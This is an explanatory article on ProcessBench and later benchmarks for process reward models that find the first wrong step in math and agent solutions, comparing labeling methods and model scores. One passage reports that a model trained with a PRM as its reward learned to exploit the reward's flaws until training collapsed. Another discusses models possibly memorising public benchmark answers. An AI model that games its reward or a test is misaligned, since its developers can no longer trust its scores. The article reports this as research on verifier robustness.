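The PRMs in the first and last rows start from the same model, but the one trained on human labels is about nine times as likely to find these errors. Yet the two differ by only 0.6 points in Best-of-8. The team also charts results for PRMs trained on its own Monte Carlo labels, the judge's labels and the human labels. Detection on these cases rises in that order, while Best-of-8 accuracy falls.

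Two further results suggest that Best-of-N often measures how well a PRM judges the final answer. Skywork-PRM-7B, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and two other open PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The team also tested Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model, which is trained to score whole solutions. It scored 68.9 in Best-of-8, higher than any PRM in the comparison of labels, but only 38.9 on ProcessBench.

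ProcessBench and Best-of-8 results don't always conflict. Xie and colleagues cleaned up the Monte Carlo labels for one PRM in two stages, and its ProcessBench average rose from 30.4 to 44.3 and then to 57.4, while its Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5 to 74.7 and then to 75.9. So better checking of steps can also help to pick answers. But Best-of-8 is an imprecise measure of how well PRMs check steps, because PRMs with very different abilities to find errors score within a point or two of each other.

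### Consensus filtering

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues used both Monte Carlo labeling and a judge model, and kept only the solutions where the two agreed on the position of the first error. In the train example, Monte Carlo labeling points to step 1 and a competent judge would point to step 0, so the filter would keep this misleading example out of the PRM's training data. It should also remove most other solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, if the judge detects the error. The filter can't remove mistakes that both methods make.

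About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained after filtering. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on the full set with Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. Hard and soft labels had performed about equally on the noisy data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. A stricter rule for hard labels, which required more than one completion to succeed, worsened the results on both tests.

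The team then used this method to build two PRMs, which it released with open weights. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 78.3. The 7B model beat GPT-4o and every open critic in the original results, including QwQ-32B-Preview, but o1-mini scored well above both PRMs. On the 521 cases with right answers but wrong steps, the 7B model located 56% of the errors and the 72B model located 66%. Both also beat majority voting in Best-of-8, scoring 67.6 and 69.3 respectively.

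Filtering alone can't explain a score of 73.5, since a PRM trained on the filtered part of the 860,000 solutions scored only about 46.5, the score reached with the judge's labels. Much of the rest probably came from more training data. Ding and colleagues list 1.5 million training samples for the 7B model, more than four times as many as remained after filtering in the smaller experiment.

### Labels or the type of model?

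PRMs trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct now score between 28.9 and 73.5, depending on their training data. They are all the same size and share a basic design, scoring each step without writing out any reasoning. The low scores of December 2024 are therefore mainly evidence about the training data developers were using, and much weaker evidence against PRMs in general.

This explanation is most certain for the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, whose labels came from Monte Carlo completions. It is less certain for Skywork's PRM, because Ding and colleagues list the labeling method of each PRM they compare but have no entry for it. Still, its scores look much like those of the team's own Monte Carlo PRM, strong on GSM8K and around 20 on both olympiad subsets.

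Monte Carlo labels can still be useful. Ding and colleagues reached 59.1 with 197,000 samples and no judge model, slightly above the 56.5 of the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. They used problems that the labeling model could usually solve, and softened the labels just before the supposed error, where the true error often lies. But their PRM accepted only about half of the correct olympiad solutions, and it trailed the PRM800K model on OlympiadBench, 45.9 to 50.7. They also concede that their method can't catch errors in solutions with right answers.

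Judging steps without first writing out any reasoning may still limit these PRMs. The 72B PRM has about ten times as many parameters as the 7B one but scored less than five points higher, while o1-mini, which can reason before it answers, scored almost ten points higher than the 72B PRM. Generative PRMs are meant to remove this limit by writing out their reasoning before judging a step.

The strongest evidence for the remedy comes from the Qwen team, which also made ProcessBench and presented it in the same announcement as the two PRMs. Qwen models wrote most of the benchmark's solutions and all the solutions in the PRMs' training data, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the training solutions. The experts' labels are independent of these models, but the PRMs may have an advantage on solutions that resemble their training data.

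A result from Ding and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the candidate solutions for Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B tied for first with 70.1, ahead of Skywork's 7B PRM with 69.3. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote them, Qwen's PRM scored 55.4 and Skywork's scored 57.5. Best-of-8 is a poor measure of error detection, so the result doesn't show that the ProcessBench scores are inflated. Separate ProcessBench scores for the Qwen and Llama solutions would be a better check.

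## Use since 2025 and what a score shows now

Since 2025, researchers have used ProcessBench to compare new ways to build and train checkers. Much of this work starts from the gap in scores between o1-mini and the early PRMs.

### Verifiers that reason before judging

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a generative PRM that also runs code. For each step, the model writes an analysis in words, then a short program that tests the step. It reads the program's output and answers yes or no, and the probability of "yes" is the step's score. On step 2 of math-22, such a program could print the cosines of 208° and −28°, which have opposite signs. A tester can also repeat the check eight times and average the scores. An ordinary PRM can't use this form of voting because it gives a step the same score every time.

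The training set has only 23,000 examples, all based on MATH training problems. The labels come from Monte Carlo completions, but Zhao and colleagues count a step as right only if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. Suppose that in the train problem seven of eight completions succeed from the start, but only one of eight succeeds after the wrong conversion to 2.3 hours. Under the usual hard labeling, the conversion would count as right because one completion still succeeds. Here it counts as wrong because the success rate falls to 1/7 of what it was. The reasoning model QwQ-32B then wrote the analyses and programs, and the team discarded about half of the data because QwQ's verdicts disagreed with the labels.

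GenPRM's 7B model averaged 75.2 on ProcessBench with one check per step and 80.5 with a vote over eight. Only the voting version, which writes about 60 checks for a typical solution, beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's 78.3. Most of the gain comes from the written reasoning, since a model trained on the same data to answer yes or no directly scored 60.0. With eight votes, training on written analyses alone gave 78.8, and training on code alone gave 69.6.

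A general reasoning model can do much the same without being trained as a checker. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared two ways of prompting such models. In the first, the model reviews the whole solution and names the first wrong step, as in the original ProcessBench prompt. In the second, it judges each step in a separate call. Solutions average 7.6 steps, so the second method takes about as much compute as eight votes with the first. It worked better for all four reasoning models tested.

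Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM from two of those models, the 7B and 32B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Comparing the two papers gives a rough measure of what the training added.

| Method | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, whole solution at once | 54.5 | 75.5 |
| Prompted, whole solution, eight votes | 60.9 | 77.8 |
| Prompted, each step separately | 64.8 | 78.6 |
| GenPRM, one check per step | 75.2 | 77.6 |
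| Prompted, each step separately, with voting | 73.7 | 82.8 |
| GenPRM, eight checks per step | 80.5 | 82.6 |

Training raised the 7B model's score by about ten points without voting and seven with it. At 32B it made no visible difference, even though GenPRM could also run code. The papers used different prompts and sampling settings, so gaps of about a point mean little, but a larger reasoning model apparently needs no special training to reach this level.

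One of the newest generative PRMs has not raised scores much further. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) have their model judge each step using its own earlier verdicts and the steps that follow. Their 4B model scored 74.3, slightly above the Qwen team's larger 7B PRM, and their 14B model scored 75.8. They report a lead of 5.4 points over strong baselines, but their ProcessBench comparison leaves out both Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models and GenPRM's results with voting.

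### PRMs trained without human step labels

Other researchers have used ProcessBench to find out how much a PRM depends on labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained one with neither step labels nor known final answers. Their method uses the probabilities that an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to plus and minus signs placed after the steps:

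1. Take a solution and guess where the first error is. Put a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the guessed one.
2. Read off the probability that the language model gives to each sign, and multiply them to score the guess.
3. Score guesses for many solutions in one long text, so that the solutions already marked serve as examples for the next.
4. Train a PRM by reinforcement learning to make guesses that score well together.

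In an invented three-step solution, the probabilities of a plus sign at steps 0, 1 and 2 are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. An error in step 1 scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. An error in step 0 scores 0.10, an error in step 2 scores 0.25, and no error scores 0.11, so step 1 is the best guess. Scoring solutions together can give a high total simply because every solution has its error in the same place, so Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction.

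The baseline was the same language model scoring each solution on its own. The trained PRM beat it by 8.5 points on GSM8K, 9.8 on MATH and about 13 on each olympiad subset, raising the average from 37 to 48. That average is well above most open PRMs of 2024, but below the 56.5 the Qwen team reached with human labels and a smaller model.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, tested more directly what the labels contribute. Their PRM predicts two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a sound argument (α), and that it repairs a broken one (β). If p is the probability that the argument was sound before the step, then afterwards it is

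p′ = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

With p = 0.9, α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the new value is 0.28. A later step with a high β can raise the value again. Because each value depends on the one before, a label for the final answer also affects what the model learns about earlier steps. This allowed Gan and colleagues to combine a fifth of PRM800K's human step labels with cheaper labels for whole solutions. They then removed each kind in turn.

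| Training labels | ProcessBench | Best-of-N | Beam search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and final answers | 65.8 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.4 |
| Steps only | 58.3 | 72.0 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Final answers only | 56.2 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

In beam search, the PRM chooses which unfinished solutions a model should continue. The last column gives a model's accuracy on six math tests after training with the PRM's scores as part of its reward. Without step labels, the ProcessBench score falls by 9.6 points while Best-of-N accuracy barely changes, so human step labels still help locate errors. But the PRM trained on step labels alone does slightly better on ProcessBench than the one trained on final answers alone and worse on every other measure, so choosing between those two by ProcessBench score would select the worse one for guiding a search.

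Gadetsky and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Ten PRMs, including several whose ProcessBench averages range from 26.6 to 73.5, scored between 60.0 and 60.8 in Best-of-8. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to completion with their own PRM as the only reward. With a PRM of the same design trained on human labels, training collapsed within 50 iterations because the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Training a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, broke down with either PRM. A PRM's ability to find errors in a fixed set of solutions is evidently different from its ability to resist exploitation by a model trained to maximize its scores.

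### How recent general models score

General models have caught up with or passed most specialized PRMs. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models alongside their own FARE-20B, which they trained from gpt-oss-20B on a range of evaluation tasks. *LSR-Ben* gives scores for models from 2026, with extended reasoning off and on.

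| Model | Average F1 without extended reasoning | Average F1 with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 |

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 84.6, FARE-20B 84.4, gpt-oss-120B 83.5 and gpt-oss-20B 73.9. The most striking result in the table may be that Qwen3-4B, a small model not trained as a checker, matches the Qwen team's 7B PRM when it uses extended reasoning.

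None of these models reaches the 87.9 that Zheng and colleagues reported for o1-mini in 2024, though higher scores are possible. The lower scores don't show that checking has got worse, because the three groups ran their own tests and a change of prompt alone can move a score by ten points. None of the groups tested newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

The newer models may also be stricter than the annotators. On *LSR-Ben*'s own solutions, GPT-5.5 objected to a step before the labeled error in 41.7% of faulty cases and missed the error in only 18.1%. If it does the same on ProcessBench, some of the answers marked wrong could identify real flaws that the experts let pass, though others will be false alarms. Among models scoring in the 80s, a lead of a few points may therefore reflect closer agreement with the annotators' standards more than better mathematical ability.

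### From ProcessBench to harder proofs

*Hard2Verify* provides the best evidence on whether a high ProcessBench score carries over to harder work. Salesforce researchers released it in October 2025 and published it at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. After filtering, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labeling every step and judged 780 wrong.

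Most of the questions (78.5%) are open-ended, so a checker can't compare the final answer with a known one. The grading is also stricter than in ProcessBench. A step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, or if it uses a result without stating and applying it properly.

*Hard2Verify* includes the same first-error task as ProcessBench. The ProcessBench figures for GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models below are those of Xu and colleagues.

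| Model | ProcessBench | *Hard2Verify*, first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 73.9 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

The models rank in broadly the same order here as on ProcessBench, but the gaps between them differ. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B are one point apart on ProcessBench and nine points apart here. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 41 points lower here than on ProcessBench, which puts it behind gpt-oss-20B, a model it had beaten there.

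Weaker general models fail mainly because they approve nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B's published averages imply that it recognized about 98% of the correct solutions but located only about 1% of the errors. In one case from *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The experts rejected the step, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the gap.

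The Qwen PRMs' score of 37.3 is weak but well above chance. The paper describes them as performing below random guessing, but its baseline of 50 suits a yes-or-no question, and guessing would score far lower when a model must name the step that contains the error.

No single cause explains the drop. *Hard2Verify* combines harder problems, solutions from stronger models and stricter grading. Some evidence suggests that the model writing the solutions matters, because the verifiers caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with Gemini's. The verifier's strength matters too, since the ranking roughly follows how well the models solve such problems themselves. Separating these causes would require changing one at a time, for example by having new models solve ProcessBench's problems and grading the results under its original rules.

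*Hard2Verify* also reports that the three models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had got right. This shows only that the models do better than approving every step, because a model that did that would judge exactly as many steps correctly as it had got right.

### Solutions that correct themselves

Scoring only the first error suits short solutions that don't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often try an idea, notice that it fails and start again, as in some of the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues studied. A first-error label can mark where the failed attempt began, but a checker gets no credit for recognizing that the solution later corrected it.

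One line of work addresses this by judging every step. PRMBench, a benchmark from 2025, does so on correct solutions into which a language model has inserted errors. This gives control over the type of error but may not produce the mistakes that models make naturally. Its results can differ greatly from those on ProcessBench. In the *GPRM* paper's figures, o1-mini leads GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench but by only two on PRMBench. Skywork-PRM-7B trails Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 31 points on ProcessBench but is almost level with it on PRMBench.

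The second is to build checkers that can recognize when a later step corrects a mistake. *Beyond the First Error* also labels training steps after the first mistake, so that a PRM can learn when an error carries on and when it stops. The repair probability used by Gan and colleagues has the same purpose. The GPRM team shows its model the later steps, and reports that this cut the share of cases in which a checker named the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. It attributes most of the drop to the checker no longer mistaking detours for errors. This works for a finished solution, but during a search the system has to generate the later steps first.

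### Outside mathematics

*LSR-Ben* applies the ProcessBench task to 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.4 on it, less than half its ProcessBench score. General models' scores dropped less. With extended reasoning, Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4 on ProcessBench and 64.4 on *LSR-Ben*, while GPT-5.5 scored 80.1 and 58.9. VersaPRM, an 8B model trained on more than mathematics, scored only 51.5 on ProcessBench, but its 34.1 on *LSR-Ben* was higher than the score of every math PRM except Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. A ProcessBench score is therefore a poor guide to choosing a PRM for another field.

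PRMs and general models also fail in different ways. The four best PRMs missed an average of 52.7% of errors, about twice the rate of the four best general models. The general models more often flagged an error too early.

Agents act through tools over many steps, so a wrong step may be a bad action rather than a false statement. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests 20 models on runs by tool-using agents. It measures the share of all steps that a model labels correctly and the share of runs in which the model finds the first error. The second measure is plain accuracy over all runs, so its values aren't comparable with ProcessBench F1.

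*CatchBench* (2026) includes a related task in which a model reads a failed run and names the step that decided the failure. GPT-5.5 was right 45% of the time, compared with 21% for the best method that used only the structure of the run. Later models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, still missed about half. The decisive mistake may not be the first one, and the models saw shortened versions of the steps, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the agent setting itself.

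### Public problems and labels

ProcessBench's problems and labels are both public, so developers may have trained later models on either, deliberately or not. A model trained on the labels could reproduce them. One trained only on the problems might have memorized the correct final answers, which would help it reject solutions that end in wrong ones but would help much less with the 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step.

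None of the results above establishes that this has happened. *Hard2Verify* uses open-ended questions partly so that a checker can't "cheat" by remembering an answer, but that design choice isn't evidence about ProcessBench. The lower scores on *Hard2Verify* aren't conclusive either, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. A direct test would need fresh solutions to comparable unpublished problems, with labels made under the same rules and kept private. If a model did much worse on those than on ProcessBench while others did not, contamination would be a likely explanation.
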